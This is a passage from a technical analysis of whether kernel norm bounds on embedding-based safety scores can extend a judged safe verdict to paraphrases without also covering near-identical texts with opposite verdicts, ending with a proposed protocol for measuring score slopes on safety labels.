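| 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.975 |
| 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.9875 |
| 0.98 | 10 | 0.995 |
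| 0.99 | 14.1 | 0.9975 |
| 0.999 | 44.7 | 0.99975 |

A safe verdict carries over to the paraphrase at 0.96 only if no two texts anywhere with scores of +1 and −1 have a similarity above 0.84. Setting B low enough to cover ordinary paraphrases therefore assumes that no minimal pairs are closer than that. If B is raised to allow for such pairs, a verdict carries over to almost no other texts. Better estimates of B don't remove this conflict, because even the exact value would be too high to cover the paraphrase.

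A large B causes more trouble when judgments are noisy. In the earlier example with one noisy judgment, raising B from 1 to 10 raises β from 4.26 to 13.26. The lower bound for the judged text itself is then −0.33, so the rule would reject a text that the judge had called safe.

Changing the kernel barely helps. With a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, the pair with a similarity of 0.98 requires a B of only 5.1, but that kernel also changes the distances, and the guarantee still covers only pairs with a similarity of about 0.995 or higher. Rescaling the scores doesn't change which pairs are covered, since dividing every score by ten also divides B by ten.

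The conflict eases if close pairs differ only slightly in harm. Suppose the closest pair with opposite verdicts is two texts about baths, with scores of +0.1 and −0.1 and a similarity of 0.98. Then B could be as low as 1, and the verdict on a text with a score of +1 would carry over to every text whose similarity to it is above 0.5. This works only if judges give graded scores and the space contains no pair like the radiator advice.

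### What the norm bound adds

Extra judgments can cover texts that a single judgment doesn't. If they rely on distance alone, the number needed grows quickly with the number of directions in which texts vary. Each judgment covers a radius of 0.1 when B is 10, and the paraphrase is 0.28 away. Covering everything within 0.28 of one text takes at least 181 judgments if texts vary in five directions, and about a billion if they vary in 20.

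The norm bound allows more than this because it also limits the shape of the score. In the earlier example with a linear kernel and five numbers per text, five judgments determined every score to within ±0.64 when B was 1. With B at 10 and the same noise, ten judgments in each of the five directions, or 50 in total, would determine every score to within ±0.52. These could cover the whole space, including minimal pairs, except for texts with scores close to zero.

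The strongest assumption, that the score is linear, therefore reduces the number of judgments needed by far the most. It also has the least support, because Kadadekar's linear classifiers misclassified many human-labelled replies, and the insulin example shows how a score can fail to be linear. More flexible kernels don't require linearity, but with them judgments on distant texts help less, so more judgments are needed.

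### Measuring slopes on safety labels

Researchers can measure how steeply a score changes in a given embedding. Tang, Yang and Song (2024) developed a test for this in *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression*, using numerical tasks such as predicting a mathematical function's value from inputs written as text.

1. Shift and scale each entry of the embeddings so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset.
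2. For each input x, find its nearest neighbour x′ and compute the Lipschitz factor |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, where φ(x) is the embedding of x.
3. Adjust the factors for the number of entries in the embedding, so that short and long embeddings are comparable.

The test produces a distribution of slopes. Tang and colleagues compared these distributions for language-model embeddings and for ordinary numerical features on 23 functions. Where the language-model embeddings had more slopes near zero, they tended to give better predictions. The test can therefore show which of two embeddings suits a task, but it doesn't give an upper limit on the slope.

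No published study appears to have run this test on safety labels, with or without minimal pairs. The closest test is in *Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022), which estimates label smoothness as the share of nearby points with a different label, but uses datasets unrelated to safety.

With safety verdicts of +1 and −1, each slope is either zero or 2 divided by the distance, so the test needs some changes.

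1. Collect model outputs and have several people judge each one. Resolve their disagreements first, because two different verdicts on identical texts would give an infinite slope.
2. For each output, write a paraphrase, a small edit that changes the verdict and a small edit that doesn't, and have people judge these too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers a model for a broader kind of pair. For every subcategory of harmful prompt, it creates a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent or framing. Researchers would need to write equivalents for outputs.
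3. Measure distances between embeddings of length 1, without rescaling the entries, if the results are to say anything about B. Rescaling can enlarge an entry that marks negation, so a second run with rescaling would show whether a different kernel might work better.
4. Compute each text's slope to the nearest text with the opposite verdict, as well as to its nearest neighbour. If a text's nearest neighbour is a paraphrase and the next nearest is a minimal pair, the original test records a slope of zero and misses the danger.
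5. Report natural neighbours and written pairs separately, and give the largest slopes as well as the average. Otherwise the result depends on how many pairs the researchers chose to write.

Using the largest slope instead of the average makes a large difference. Suppose 990 of 1,000 texts have a nearest neighbour with the same verdict, and the other ten have one with the opposite verdict at a distance of 0.2. The average slope is 0.1, which would suggest that one safe verdict covers the entire space. The largest slope is 10, which limits the guarantee to similarities above 0.995.

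A useful Lipschitz guarantee would require the closest texts with opposite verdicts to be at least twice as far apart as ordinary paraphrases. But in all seven models that Mahajan and colleagues compared, replacing one word of a neutral sentence with its antonym moved the sentence's embedding less than paraphrasing did. If texts with opposite safety labels show the same pattern, no Lipschitz constant B can cover paraphrases in those embeddings and exclude minimal pairs. Even if a safety-trained embedding reversed the pattern, the largest slope found would only be a lower limit on B.
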